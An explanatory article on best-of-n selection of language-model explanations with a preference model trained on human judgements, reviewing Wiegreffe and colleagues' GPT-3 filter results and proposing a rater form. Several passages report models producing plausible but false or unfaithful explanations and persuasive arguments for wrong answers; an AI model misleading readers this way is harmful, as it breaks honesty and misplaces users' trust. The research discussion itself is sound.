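# Training a preference model on human judgements to select explanations sampled from a language model

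## What it means to select explanations with a preference model

Language models can write free-text explanations that tell a human reader why an answer, label or claim holds. A model can write a different explanation each time it receives the same question, and some will be better than others. A second model, called a preference model, can help find the better ones. People judge a modest number of the language model's explanations, and the preference model learns to predict those judgements. It then scores the explanations that the language model writes for each new question, and the reader gets the one with the highest score.

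Selecting explanations with a preference model leaves the language model unchanged. People don't have to write thousands of explanations for it to imitate, and they don't have to check the candidates for each new question by hand.

### The procedure, with an example

A language model, called the generator, writes the explanations. It produces one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, and at each step it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Under greedy decoding, the program always takes the most probable token, so a given question yields the same text on every run. Under sampling, the program draws the next token at random according to these probabilities. An unlikely word early on can change the rest of the text, so ten runs on one question can give ten different explanations, called candidates.

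Suppose that the question is why salt melts ice on a road, and that four runs give these:

- A: "Salt dissolves in the thin film of water on the ice and makes brine. Brine freezes at a lower temperature than pure water, so the ice goes on melting even when the road is a little below 0 °C."
- B: "Salt lowers the freezing point of water."
- C: "Salt reacts with the ice and gives off heat, much as a hand warmer does, and the warmth spreads until the ice has turned to water."
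- D: "Salt melts the ice on a road because it is a substance that turns ice into water."

A is correct and clear. B is also correct, but readers who don't already know the chemistry get little from it. C is fluent but false, because ordinary road salt takes in a little heat as it dissolves. D restates the question.

People now judge candidates like these for a sample of questions. They usually make pairwise comparisons, in which a rater sees two candidates for the same question and picks the better one, but they can also accept or reject candidates one at a time. The judgements are the training data for the preference model, which many papers call a reward model. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, describe the common way to build one, which is to replace the final output layer of a pretrained language model with a layer that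 outputs a single number. The resulting model reads a question together with one candidate and returns a score. Training adjusts the model until the candidates that raters preferred tend to score above the ones they passed over. Only the differences between scores are meaningful, since adding five to every score wouldn't change any comparison.

The last step is selection, using a method called best-of-n. For a new question, the generator produces n candidates, the preference model scores them, and the program returns the one with the highest score. If the scores were 1.9 for A, 1.6 for C, 0.4 for B and −1.2 for D, best-of-4 would return A. If none of the four runs had produced A, it would have returned C, and the reader would have received a false explanation with no sign that another would have scored higher.

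Selection leaves the generator alone but changes what readers see. A generator might write something like D in half of its runs while best-of-n almost never returns it, so the explanations that come out follow a different distribution from the ones that went in. The KL divergence (for Kullback and Leibler) measures the size of that change. With p for the distribution after selection and q for the generator's own, the standard definition, which *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) also uses, is

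KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) · log [p(y) / q(y)],

where the sum runs over every possible explanation y. It is zero when the two distributions agree, and it grows as selection favours explanations that the generator seldom writes. Take a generator that can write only two explanations and writes each half of the time. A rule that always returns the first one has moved log 2, or about 0.69, away from it.

The quantity matters because a preference model's scores are less reliable outside the range of texts it was trained on. Selecting too hard on those scores can make explanations worse, a failure called over-optimisation.

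### The rule and the scorer

Best-of-n draws n candidates and returns the one with the highest score, but it doesn't specify where the scores come from. A preference model is one of several possible sources, so the two are not competing methods.

The generator itself can also score candidates, since it assigns a probability to every text it writes. Choosing the most probable candidate gives the likelihood baseline, which needs no human judgements and is therefore the natural baseline for a preference model to beat. A second language model can act as a judge, with written instructions on what to look for. For summaries, researchers long used ROUGE, which automatically measures how much a text's wording overlaps with a reference written by a person. ROUGE can score explanations in the same way, using a reference explanation. People can also score the candidates themselves. The human-picked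 best, the result when people choose among the same candidates, is the ceiling for any preference model that tries to predict their choices.

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) showed how much the choice of scorer matters in best-of-n selection. They selected summaries of Reddit posts using ROUGE and each of several preference models, then asked people to compare the selected summaries with human-written ones. As n grew, quality peaked sooner, and at a substantially lower level, with ROUGE than with any of the preference models.

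A preference model also has uses outside best-of-n. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training technique best known from ChatGPT, developers use the scores to adjust the generator's weights, usually with a penalty on the KL divergence to keep the generator close to its starting point. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook that shares its title with the survey, stresses that best-of-n does not modify the generator. *RewardBench 2* (2025), a benchmark for preference models, likewise treats best-of-n as a way to use more computation when answering, though papers often report it as a baseline for RLHF training.

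The terms in this literature are confusing. "Reranking" covers any ordering of sampled candidates by score, and best-of-n keeps only the top candidate. "Rejection sampling" is more confusing because some papers use it as a synonym for best-of-n, while Lambert uses it for a different procedure, in which developers then fine-tune the generator on the winning texts.

### Why it can work

Selecting explanations with a preference model works only if the candidates differ in quality and people can tell which are better, even when they could not have written those explanations themselves.

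The first depends on the generator, and for explanations the early evidence was encouraging. In *Reframing Human-AI Collaboration for Generating Free-Text Explanations*, Wiegreffe, Hessel and colleagues (2021) found that adding four sampled explanations to the greedy one raised the share of commonsense questions with at least one explanation acceptable to all three judges from 46.3% to 79.5%. But the sampled explanations were worse on average than the greedy one, so picking one of the five at random would have lowered the average quality, and a selection method was needed to find the good ones.

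The second, that telling a good answer from a bad one is far easier than producing a good one, is closer to a widely shared intuition than a finding. Lambert counts it among the core reasons why preference data works so well, and Liu and colleagues make the same point about comparing two responses rather than writing an ideal one from scratch. In the salt question, plenty of people who could not write A from memory can see at a glance that D is empty and that A is more informative than B. But seeing that C is false takes some chemistry, and a rater without it may well prefer C to B because C is fuller and easier to picture. Judging is easier than writing only for the faults a judge can notice, and a preference model trained on those judgements will reward the faults that raters miss.

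There is some evidence that models have a similar gap. In *Explanation Quality Assessment as Ranking with Listwise Rewards*, Bailleux, Mukherjee and colleagues (2026) compared direct generation with generating several explanations and reranking them. Each explanation had to say why one sentence does or does not follow from another. Reranking raised average quality from 3.1 to 3.8 out of 5 and cut errors from 28% to 15%, which they attribute to models being better at discriminating quality than at generating it. I would not rely on this result for human preferences, however, because people supplied only the best of the five grades of explanation in the training data. Templates supplied the other four, down to nonsense such as "Penguin migration patterns suggest umbrella distribution." Ranking that below a sensible explanation is much easier than ranking C below A.

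### Three things "good" can mean

A rater who is asked for the better explanation has to decide what "better" means, and there are at least three answers.

Plausibility is how convincing an explanation seems to a reader. A false explanation can be very plausible, as C is to anyone who has forgotten their chemistry.

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reports what caused the model's answer. Suppose a model advises a council to salt its roads tonight and explains why. The chemistry in the explanation is right, but the advice may have come from something else entirely, such as a mention of schools in the question, and a reader couldn't tell this from the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, therefore argue that human judgement should play no part in measuring faithfulness, since people who understood the model well enough to judge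 would not need the explanation. Their judgements measure plausibility instead. Other measurements are also indirect, because researchers cannot observe a model's decision process directly. The thesis *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats faithfulness as an open validation problem because conclusions about it vary across tasks and models.

An explanation's decision usefulness is how much it raises the rate at which its readers decide correctly. In *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning*, Shu, Guo and colleagues (2026) make this precise for choices with two options by scoring an explanation as the probability that a person who sees it and the case picks the right option. Suppose the council must decide whether to send out the salt lorries at −25 °C, a temperature at which ordinary salt cannot melt ice.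 A and B both give the reader a reason to ask how far the freezing point falls. C gives no such reason, and someone who believed it would send the lorries.

A useful explanation is not necessarily faithful either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words in the input when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would learn to trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, but the highlights would reveal nothing about how the model reached its answer.

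A preference model trained only on raters' answers to "which is better?" therefore learns mostly about plausibility. It learns about usefulness only to the extent that raters can sense what would help them, and it gets no direct information about faithfulness.

### From summaries to explanations

Lambert traces the modern form of learning a score from human comparisons to a 2017 study in which people chose between short stretches of play in Atari games. Researchers applied the method to language models in 2019. In 2020, Stiennon and colleagues at OpenAI collected more than 64,000 comparisons between summaries and trained preference models on them. They used those models mainly for reinforcement learning and, to a lesser extent, for best-of-n. People preferred the summaries from their 1.3-billion-parameter model to the human-written references 61% of the time, compared with 43% for a model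 ten times the size that had only learned to imitate references. In December 2021, *WebGPT*, by Nakano, Hilton and colleagues, extended the approach to explanations. It took questions from the Reddit forum "Explain Like I'm Five", let a version of OpenAI's language model GPT-3 search the web for answers, and applied best-of-n with a preference model. People preferred the selected answers to those of the human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to the highest-voted Reddit answers 69% of the time. In the same month, Wiegreffe and colleagues applied the procedure to explanations in a narrower sense, where the answer is already fixed and the text only has to say why it holds.

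## The first direct test: selecting GPT-3's explanations

In 2021, researchers usually got a model to write explanations by paying crowdworkers to write thousands of them and training the model to imitate the results. Wiegreffe and colleagues instead had GPT-3 write several explanations for each question and asked crowdworkers to mark each one as acceptable or not. They then trained a second model on these marks to choose which explanation to return. They presented the work in July 2022 at NAACL, a computational linguistics conference.

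The researchers call the second model an acceptability filter. It serves as a preference model, but it was trained on yes-or-no judgements of single explanations rather than pairwise comparisons. They used pairwise comparisons only in evaluation, to compare GPT-3's explanations with ones that people had written.

### The questions and their answers

The questions came from two datasets. CommonsenseQA has multiple-choice questions about everyday life, such as what results from applying for a job (the answer is being employed). SNLI gives two sentences, and the task is to say whether the first implies the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. In one SNLI example, the first sentence describes a dog carrying an object in the snow, and the second describes the dog asleep in its dog house. The sentences contradict each other, and GPT-3's explanation was "A dog cannot carry something while asleep."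 The researchers tested on 250 questions from each dataset.

Each prompt gave GPT-3 the correct answer, because in pilot studies the researchers found it hard not to mark down explanations for answers they disagreed with. For the same reason, they hid the other options from the raters and told them to treat the given answer as correct. This makes the judgements easier to interpret, but the test doesn't cover readers who don't yet know whether the answer is right.

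The 175-billion-parameter Davinci version of GPT-3, which had not been trained to follow instructions, generated the explanations. It learned the task from 8 to 24 worked examples in each prompt, with explanations that the researchers had written.

### Five candidates, three raters and a filter

For each question, GPT-3 wrote one explanation by greedy decoding and four by sampling. Three raters judged each explanation, and for the main tests the researchers counted it as acceptable only if all three accepted it.

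By that standard, adding the samples raised the share of questions with at least one acceptable explanation from 46.3% to 79.5% on CommonsenseQA and from 31.5% to 51.2% on SNLI. But only 25.1% of the CommonsenseQA samples and 11.3% of the SNLI samples were acceptable. Nearly half of the SNLI questions had no candidate that all three raters accepted, so no filter could have selected an acceptable explanation for them.

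To train the filter, the researchers put 991 more CommonsenseQA questions and 1,000 more SNLI questions through the same steps. Including the test questions, each task had about 6,200 candidates and 19,000 judgements. The instructions told raters to accept an explanation if part of it was acceptable and sufficient, even if the rest was nonsensical or rambling. A longer explanation is more likely to contain such a part, so the filter may have learned to tolerate some padding.

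The researchers fine-tuned two language models, T5-Large and the larger T0-3B. Given a question, its answer and one explanation, each model learned to predict whether raters would accept the explanation. The researchers used the predicted probability as the score for best-of-5. In training, they labelled an explanation positive if at least two of three raters accepted it, because this gave the best results in preliminary experiments, even under the stricter test.

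### How much of the gap the filter closed

The table shows the percentage of test questions for which each selection method returned an explanation that all three raters accepted. The filters are the T0-3B versions, and their figures are averages over five training runs. The last column uses a second group of raters, who took no part in the earlier rounds. For the human-picked best, a question counts if any of its five candidates was acceptable.

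| Way of choosing | CommonsenseQA | SNLI | SNLI, new raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 30.6 | 14.7 | 13.6 |
| Filter that sees only the explanation | 47.3 | 30.9 | 27.8 |
| Likelihood baseline | 52.0 | 32.0 | 31.6 |
| Filter trained on one judgement per candidate | 57.4 | 38.5 | 36.2 |
| Filter trained on three judgements per candidate | 59.9 | 38.7 | 35.0 |
| Human-picked best | 82.0 | 52.4 | 46.4 |

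On CommonsenseQA, the explanations humans picked as best scored 30.0 points above the likelihood baseline, and the filter gained 7.9 of those points, about 26% of the gap. On SNLI, it gained 6.7 of 20.4 points, about 33%. The smaller T5-Large filter reached 55.4% on CommonsenseQA and closed only about 11% of the gap.

GPT-3's greedy explanation was also its most probable candidate for about 97% of the questions, so the likelihood baseline nearly always keeps the greedy explanation and discards the samples. This closes more than 40% of the gap between a random choice and the human-picked best on both tasks. To improve on it, the filter had to identify the cases where a sampled explanation was better than the greedy one, even though the samples were generally worse.

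The gains are small, about 20 out of 250 questions on CommonsenseQA and 17 on SNLI. The standard errors that Wiegreffe and colleagues report, 1.1 and 0.7 points, cover only the variation between training runs, not the variation from which 250 questions were in the test. The direction of the result is more certain than its size, since the filter also beat likelihood on the separate development questions for both tasks, by 6.8 and 4.8 points.

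The ceiling is uncertain too. When raters often disagree, some mediocre candidates will win three acceptances by chance, and five candidates per question give five chances for this to happen. A filter can learn what raters tend to accept but can't predict these lucky acceptances, so part of the remaining gap may be impossible to close. The ratings do seem to have been noisy. Selecting by likelihood scored 52.0% on CommonsenseQA, although it almost always returns the greedy explanation, which scored only 46.3% in the earlier measurement of headroom. Those two figures cannot come from the same ratings of the same questions, and the difference between them is nearly three quarters of the filter's gain.

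### What the filter had learned

To test how well a filter could do by rewarding clean prose and ignoring the question, the researchers trained a version on the explanations alone. It easily beat random choice but did worse than selecting by likelihood on both tasks. The full filter beat it by 12.6 points on CommonsenseQA and 7.8 on SNLI. Surface quality seems to explain much of what raters accept, but the full filter's improvement over likelihood came from using the question and answer together with the explanation.

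One CommonsenseQA question asks where there would be an auditorium with only one person speaking, and the answer is a university campus. GPT-3's most probable explanation was that auditoriums are for lectures, with no mention of a university. The filter instead picked the explanation that campuses often use their auditoriums for lectures, and the raters accepted it. But for an SNLI question about two men in kilts, the filter passed over a short explanation that the raters had accepted and returned a long, garbled one.

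Collecting three judgements for each candidate helped little. When the researchers trained the filter on one randomly chosen judgement per candidate, about 5,000 in total, it lost 2.5 points on CommonsenseQA and only 0.2 on SNLI.

The new raters are a harder test because a filter can learn the habits of the people who trained it. With them, the full filter's lead over likelihood on SNLI fell from 6.7 points to 3.4, and the share of the gap it closed fell from 33% to 23%. The version with one judgement per candidate kept a lead of 4.6 points. Wiegreffe and colleagues call the results with the two groups comparable and conclude that the filter did not overfit to its raters. Average precision, which is high when acceptable candidates rank above unacceptable ones across the whole test set, supports their conclusion, as it rose slightly from 47.6 to 49.5. But the full filter's lead, which fell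 by about half, is measured on the top candidate, and that is the only one a reader sees.

The researchers also asked raters to score specific qualities of the explanations, from −1 to 1, for the 156 CommonsenseQA questions and 91 SNLI questions where the filter rejected the greedy explanation. The explanations the filter chose offered more new information than the greedy ones (0.7 against 0.1 on CommonsenseQA, 0.5 against 0.0 on SNLI) and supported the answer better (0.9 against 0.5, and 0.5 against −0.2). They were less grammatical (0.8 against 1.0, and 0.7 against 0.9), but this is a sensible trade, since a grammatical restatement of the question explains nothing. Raters did not score the rejected samples on these qualities, so some of the extra information may come from sampling rather than from the filter.

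### Against explanations that people wrote

The pairwise comparisons used three sets of crowd-written explanations: CoS-E and ECQA for CommonsenseQA, and e-SNLI for SNLI. Raters saw one of these explanations beside GPT-3's for the same question and chose the better one or called a tie. The table gives the percentage of judgements that favoured GPT-3 at three stages of the project.

| Reference explanations | Crowd-written examples in the prompt | Researchers' own examples in the prompt | Researchers' examples plus filter |
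|---|---|---|---|
| CoS-E | 44.8 | 78.9 | 93.5 |
| ECQA | 34.4 | 45.7 | 70.1 |
| e-SNLI | 24.8 | 40.7 | 43.2 |

The filter helped most against ECQA, where it added 24.4 points. Against CoS-E and e-SNLI, it helped less than the earlier step of rewriting the worked examples in the prompt. Improving the prompt should probably come before collecting judgements, because the judgements are specific to the generator's output and may need to be collected again if the prompt changes.

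The three sets are not equally hard to beat. Many CoS-E explanations are barely grammatical. The one for the question about job applications, for example, reads "being employed applying for job". ECQA is a better dataset, but it was at a disadvantage. Its writers had to explain why the other options were wrong as well as why the correct one was right. The raters could not see the other options, so the explanations of why they were wrong could look like clutter. Wiegreffe and colleagues acknowledge a possible slight bias against ECQA for this reason.

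On e-SNLI, the filter made almost no difference. Raters favoured the crowd-written explanation in 49.6% of judgements before filtering and 49.9% after, and GPT-3's small gain came from fewer ties. The researchers suggest two reasons. The filter replaced the greedy explanation for only 36.4% of SNLI questions, compared with 62.4% on CommonsenseQA, and GPT-3's SNLI candidates were worse, which left the filter fewer good explanations to choose from.

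### How far the raters agreed

All of these results rest on human judgements, and the raters often disagreed. Krippendorff's alpha is 1 when raters always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than chance. For the acceptability judgements, the researchers report 0.34 on CommonsenseQA and 0.39 on SNLI, although a breakdown in their appendix gives higher values for SNLI, between 0.47 and 0.51. In the test sets, the three raters disagreed on 44% of the CommonsenseQA candidates and 31% of the SNLI ones. Agreement was even lower in the final pairwise comparisons. Alpha was only 0.05 for the ECQA comparison, which showed the filter's largest gain.

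Requiring all three raters to accept an explanation is one way to handle this problem, but it counts an explanation as a failure even if two of them accept it. The appendix repeats the test with two acceptances as the threshold. Selecting by likelihood then succeeds for 79.6% of CommonsenseQA questions, the filter for 85.8% and the human-picked best for 97.6%. The figures for SNLI are 51.2%, 60.3% and 81.2%. The filter closes about 34% of the gap between likelihood and the human-picked best on CommonsenseQA and 30% on SNLI, so the estimate of between a quarter and a third doesn't depend much on the threshold.

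### Explaining an answer the model would not have given

When GPT-3 answered the questions itself, it got 50.8% of CommonsenseQA and 46% of SNLI right. The researchers compared its explanations for the questions it got right with those for the questions it got wrong. All of these explanations were for correct answers, which the prompt had supplied. On CommonsenseQA, average acceptability was 0.5 for both groups on a scale from −1 to 1. On SNLI, it was slightly higher for the questions GPT-3 got wrong, at 0.1 against −0.1. An acceptable explanation therefore did not indicate that GPT-3 would have chosen the answer it explained, which is a problem for faithfulness. Wiegreffe and colleagues advised against using such explanations in real-world products until researchers understood this better.

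They did not ask GPT-3 to defend wrong answers, but later studies did ask models to do so. *Evaluating GPT-3 Generated Explanations for Hateful Content Moderation* (2023) found that GPT-3 explained tweets poorly when the prompt gave the wrong label. GPT-4o, a newer OpenAI model, was more persuasive. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), Palta, Wiegreffe and colleagues had it argue for and against answers to 100 commonsense questions, half of them from CommonsenseQA. People then rated how plausible each answer was from 1 to 5. On the CommonsenseQA questions, an argument for a wrong answer raised that answer's average rating by 0.45, and an argument against the correct answer lowered its average rating by 1.08.

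Even arguments for the correct answer lowered its rating, by 0.44. Palta and colleagues suggest that people who read an argument for something obvious may infer that it is less certain than they had thought. The wrong answers are a bigger concern for selection, because Wiegreffe and colleagues' filter was trained only on explanations of correct answers, and raters were told not to question those answers. If a system supplied a wrong answer, such a filter could well select the most convincing argument for it.

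### What later work has changed

*Situated Natural Language Explanations* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2023) reused the released T5-Large version of the filter as an automatic measure of quality for explanations from newer models. One CommonsenseQA question describes three of ten apples falling from a tree and asks what this is an example of (answer: a math problem). ChatGPT explained that the scenario involves subtracting 3 from 10 to find how many apples remain, and the filter scored this 0.494 out of 1. A vaguer explanation about counting apples scored 0.187. The low score for a sensible explanation suggests that the filter may be unreliable on newer text, though a single question can't establish this. The filter was trained on the mistakes of one 2021 model and not on ChatGPT's style.

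In *Are Machine Rationales (Not) Useful to Humans?*, Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2023) measured whether an explanation helps its reader find the answer, rather than whether the reader finds it acceptable. People answered a question, read a model's explanation and answered again. On StrategyQA, a set of yes-or-no questions that require several facts, only 20.3% of GPT-3's explanations turned a wrong answer into a right one. In another 25.8% of cases, people were wrong after reading the explanation. Joshi and colleagues avoided CommonsenseQA and SNLI-style questions because people already do better than models on them and have little to learn from an explanation. For the same reason, the original test could hardly have measured this kind of usefulness.

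The closest later repetition of the selection step is Bailleux and colleagues' reranking experiment on SNLI questions. It also produced a gain, but its training data was written from templates, so it can't show whether a filter trained on human judgements of real samples still helps with a newer generator.

Generators have improved a great deal since GPT-3, whose explanations could not beat the crowd-written ones in e-SNLI. *Can LLM-Generated Textual Explanations Enhance Model Classification Performance?* (2025) gave classifiers explanations along with the SNLI questions. GPT-4o's explanations, written without worked examples, raised accuracy by 19 percentage points over no explanations, but the crowd-written ones were still about 10 points better. *When Do Explanations Help In-Context Learning?* (Dhaini, Dejl and colleagues, 2026) found model-written explanations competitive with those from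 ECQA and e-SNLI when they served as worked examples in a prompt. Both studies measure how much explanations help other models, and people may not prefer the explanations that help most.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) provides more direct evidence from people. Participants answered questions from the LSAT, the admission test for American law schools, with help from an AI system that was right 60% of the time. Their accuracy was 48.5% with the system's prediction alone, 55.5% when they also read expert explanations, and 72.5% when they also read explanations from a language model. They rated the language model's explanations highest for clarity and trust. Even so, they overcame the system's wrong predictions less than half of the time.

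None of these studies measures how much of the gap to the best human-picked explanation a filter would close today. Better generators probably produce fewer empty or ungrammatical candidates, so a yes-or-no judgement may no longer separate them. By the looser standard of acceptance by two of three raters, 97.7% of CommonsenseQA questions already had an acceptable explanation among GPT-3's five. Palta and colleagues had the same difficulty when choosing a generator for their study. Their annotators struggled to pick the best of four explanations, from GPT-4o, its smaller version and two Llama models, because the four were so similar.

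## What to ask the people who judge explanations

Asking raters whether an explanation is acceptable, yes or no, may no longer distinguish between candidates from a newer language model. Anyone collecting judgements therefore has to decide again which kind of quality to ask about, who should judge it, what the raters see and how they answer. Mistakes in these choices carry over into the preference model, and correcting them usually means collecting the judgements again.

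### Which quality to ask about

Raters can judge whether an explanation is plausible but not whether it is faithful, even when the question seems to be about faithfulness. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants said whether an explanation had helped them understand how an AI system reached its answer. They gave the lowest ratings to the system's own reasoning traces, the text it produced before answering, and the highest to justifications generated afterwards without using that reasoning. Those justifications also made people worse at noticing wrong answers, so asking "was this helpful?" is a poor substitute for a separate experiment that tests whether explanations help people make decisions.

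Raters can therefore judge only plausibility, but the form can divide it into separate questions that they can answer, such as whether the explanation is true and whether it supports the answer. "Salt is made of sodium and chlorine" is true but doesn't explain why salt melts ice. Candidate C, which compares salt to a hand warmer, would explain the melting well if it were true.

The instructions also need to specify who the explanation is for. *T-FIX* (Havaldar, You et al., 2025) gives the example of two models that correctly predict a high risk of sepsis. One cites the patient's age of 37 and visible distress, which clinicians would not prioritise, and the other cites a temperature of 102 °F and a raised heart rate. A layperson might find both explanations convincing, but only the second gives a doctor something to check. In the salt example, A is better than B for an adult who knows no chemistry,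 while a chemist might find B sufficient and A padded.

### Who should judge

Lay raters are a poor choice for judging whether a technical explanation is correct. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) showed members of the public answers to medical questions without saying whether a doctor or GPT-3 had written them. Participants called 87% of GPT-3's low-accuracy answers valid, compared with 95% of its high-accuracy answers and 81% of doctors' answers. All three kinds averaged between 40 and 47 words, so length doesn't explain the ratings. GPT-3 is an old model, but the errors of a newer, more accurate one may be no easier to spot.

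In *But it sounded confident*, a study of chatbot medical advice, participants largely agreed with accurate advice, but they were very sceptical of inaccurate advice in some scenarios and fairly accepting of it in others. Lay raters also miss things that aren't technical. *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication* (2025) looked at conversations in which experts had called a response dismissive. In 48% of them, at least one crowdworker thought the response validated the other person's emotions or showed understanding, whereas no two experts ever disagreed in this way.

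Raters are partly aware of the problem. People who evaluated healthcare chatbots' answers in *Building Benchmarks from the Ground Up* (2025) found accuracy hard to judge and felt more confident judging clarity, relevance and conciseness.

Experts are better at judging facts, but they miss errors too. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts reviewed an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, with errors planted in some of the assessments. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct assessments.

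One sensible approach is to ask experts in the subject whether an explanation is correct, and to ask people like the intended reader the other questions. Beginners often miss errors, and experts are poor judges of whether a beginner will follow an explanation.

### What the raters see

Raters should see the question, the answer, the candidate explanations and a description of the reader, but not who or what wrote each candidate. In Shekar and colleagues' study, physicians who knew the source rated the AI's answers much less accurate than the doctors', while physicians who did not know it rated the two about the same. The evidence is weak because these were separate groups with only nine physicians in all, but hiding the source is easy.

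Giving judges a text to check against can partly make up for a lack of expertise. In *Using Natural Language Explanations to Rescale Human Judgments*, Wadhwa, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave crowdworkers a news article and had them judge answers to questions about it. For the salt question, a paragraph from a chemistry textbook would let most people see that C is wrong.

If the finished system will sometimes explain wrong answers, raters should see some explanations of wrong answers and be asked separately whether each answer is right. Wiegreffe and colleagues included no wrong answers. *Rubrik's Cube* (2025), which tests a scoring scheme for explanations, kept explanations of wrong answers in its dataset for comparison.

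People reward features of presentation that nobody asked them to judge. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed 29,347 chatbot responses that 1,396 people had rated from 1 to 100. Among responses to the same prompt, an increase of one standard deviation in length was associated with a rating 5.6 points higher, and the same increase in lists and headings with a rating 1.9 points higher. People also perceived longer responses as slightly more factual, while the density of numbers and names had almost no relation to perceived factuality. Asking about correctness therefore doesn't remove the preference for length. Some of that preference is reasonable, since a longer response can contain more of what the reader needs. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier work in which people overestimated how factual assertive responses were.

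Formatting is easy to control by showing every candidate explanation as plain text, provided the finished system will also show plain text. Length and confidence are part of the explanation itself, so researchers have to account for them in the judges' form and in the choice of pairs.

### Three ways to answer

The table shows how three common formats would handle the four salt candidates. A is clear and correct, B is correct but terse, C is fluent and false, and D restates the question.

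| Format | Likely answers | What it reveals | What it loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept or reject | Accept A and B, reject D; accept C if the rater misses the error | Whether any candidate is good enough | The order of A and B |
| Choose between two | A over B, B over D, C over D | Small differences in quality | Whether the winner is any good |
| Rate on several criteria | B is true but too short; C is informative but false | Why one candidate is better | Time, and a single agreed ranking |

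Raters can accept or reject an explanation quickly, but their verdict depends on the exact question they are asked. *WT5?!* (Narang, Roberts and colleagues, 2020), an early project that trained a model to explain its answers, asked raters whether the explanation supported the label. C would pass, because heat would melt ice.

Raters who choose between two explanations don't need a shared standard of what is acceptable. But if both explanations are false, the data still record a win for one of them, with no sign that both were bad. In *Preferred, Not Safer* (Elhassan, Sasu and colleagues, 2026), clinicians compared pairs of AI answers to medical questions without knowing which model had written them, and also scored each answer on several criteria. In 39.0% of 5,164 comparisons, the clinician had rated the preferred answer no more accurate than the other. Only 2.1% of the preferred answers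 were rated less accurate, so nearly all of the 39% were ties. A tie between two accurate answers is harmless, but you can't tell from the choice alone whether the tied answers were accurate or inaccurate.

In the same study, length, clarity and completeness together predicted the clinicians' choices slightly better than accuracy and harmlessness did. Elhassan and colleagues call the first group surface features, but completeness is not entirely superficial, since a medical answer is worse if it omits a warning. The result does show that experts' overall preferences are not purely judgements of correctness.

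Ratings on several criteria show these differences, but people use scales differently. In Wadhwa and colleagues' study, five raters judged an answer that left out the possibility that some sherpas would not return to work. Several noticed the omission but disagreed about whether it was minor or major. In *Plausibility as Failure* (2025), two evaluators complained that a chatbot's answer gave no train timetable. One gave the answer the lowest score for relevance, and the other gave it an average score. A third evaluator made no comment and gave it the highest score. Describing each point on the scale in words reduces this problem, and asking raters for a written reason makes it detectable.

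In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared the two richer formats directly. They instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to write answers to 30 legal tasks at three levels of quality, and 51 lawyers judged the results. When the lawyers chose between two answers, they picked the higher-level one 66.9% of the time. When they scored answers against a detailed list of criteria, the higher-level answer got the higher score only 54.2% of the time, counting ties as half. The median time was 1.9 minutes for a choice and 4.7 minutes for a set of scores.

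But the better answers were also longer. The researchers rewrote weaker answers to reverse which one in a pair was longer, and had lawyers judge 300 such pairs. They estimate that length accounted for about 66% of the advantage over chance. If that share held for all the pairs, choices would beat chance by about 6 points, close to the result for scoring, instead of 17. The estimate assumes that extra length helps good and bad answers equally, and in legal work some of the extra length may make an answer better. The time saved is a more certain reason to prefer comparisons.

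### A rating form

The form below combines the formats. Judges answer a few short questions about each explanation and then choose between the two, in line with Yang and colleagues' suggestion that criteria could guide a comparison rather than replace it. The form begins with an instruction such as "The reader is an adult who knows no chemistry. Treat the two explanations as anonymous, and read both to the end before you answer."

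| Question | Answers |
|---|---|
| *For each explanation* | |
| 1. Is what it states true? | Yes / a minor error / a serious error / cannot judge |
| 2. If it were all true, would it give the reader a reason to accept the answer? | Fully / partly / no / cannot judge |
| 3. Does it add relevant information to the question and answer? | Yes / a little / no / cannot judge |
| 4. Is the length right for this reader? | Too short / about right / too long |
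| *For the pair* | |
| 5. Which would you give to this reader? | Left / right / tie / cannot judge |
| 6. Is the one you chose good enough to give? (For a tie, are both?) | Yes / no / cannot judge |
| 7. What decided it? | One sentence |

A tie means that the rater has reread both explanations and would accept a coin toss between them. "Cannot judge" means that the rater lacks the knowledge to answer, and nobody should treat it as a middle score or convert it into a tie. Raters should use it for question 5 whenever a fact they can't check would change their choice, and the pair should then go to someone who can check it. Raters should never prefer an explanation with a serious error to one without a serious error.

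When comparing B with C, a rater who knows some chemistry marks C as seriously wrong and chooses B, perhaps adding that B is too short. A rater who doesn't know whether salt gives off heat should answer "cannot judge" to questions 1 and 5. If asked only to choose between the two, that rater would probably have picked C. If an expert has already answered question 1, the expert's answer decides. Elhassan and colleagues did something similar after collecting the choices, reversing a clinician's choice when that clinician had scored the rejected answer higher on accuracy or harmlessness.

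General questions about what people value can't replace the question about length. Chen and colleagues found that people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave less weight to length in their ratings of other conversations. Their stated priorities, such as how much they valued factual or creative answers, did not predict that weight.

Seven questions are a lot for a large project. For GopherCite, a system that answers questions with quotations from sources, DeepMind asked people only two questions besides which answer they preferred: whether the answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. A project can also use the whole form for a random part of the sample and only questions 5 and 6 for the rest. *Selecting the Best Few with Human Evaluators* (2026) describes a method that chooses, as the judgements come in, whether to ask next for a thumbs-up rating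 or a comparison. Its simulations assume that people are right in 85% of comparisons and 75% of ratings, so they are not evidence that comparisons are more accurate.

### Which pairs to show

The candidates should come from the generator that the finished system will use, with the same prompt and temperature. Temperature controls how often the generator draws less probable tokens. The four salt candidates might all resemble A at a low temperature, and more of them might be garbled at a high temperature. A preference model trained on garbled text learns to reject faults that will rarely occur in the finished system.

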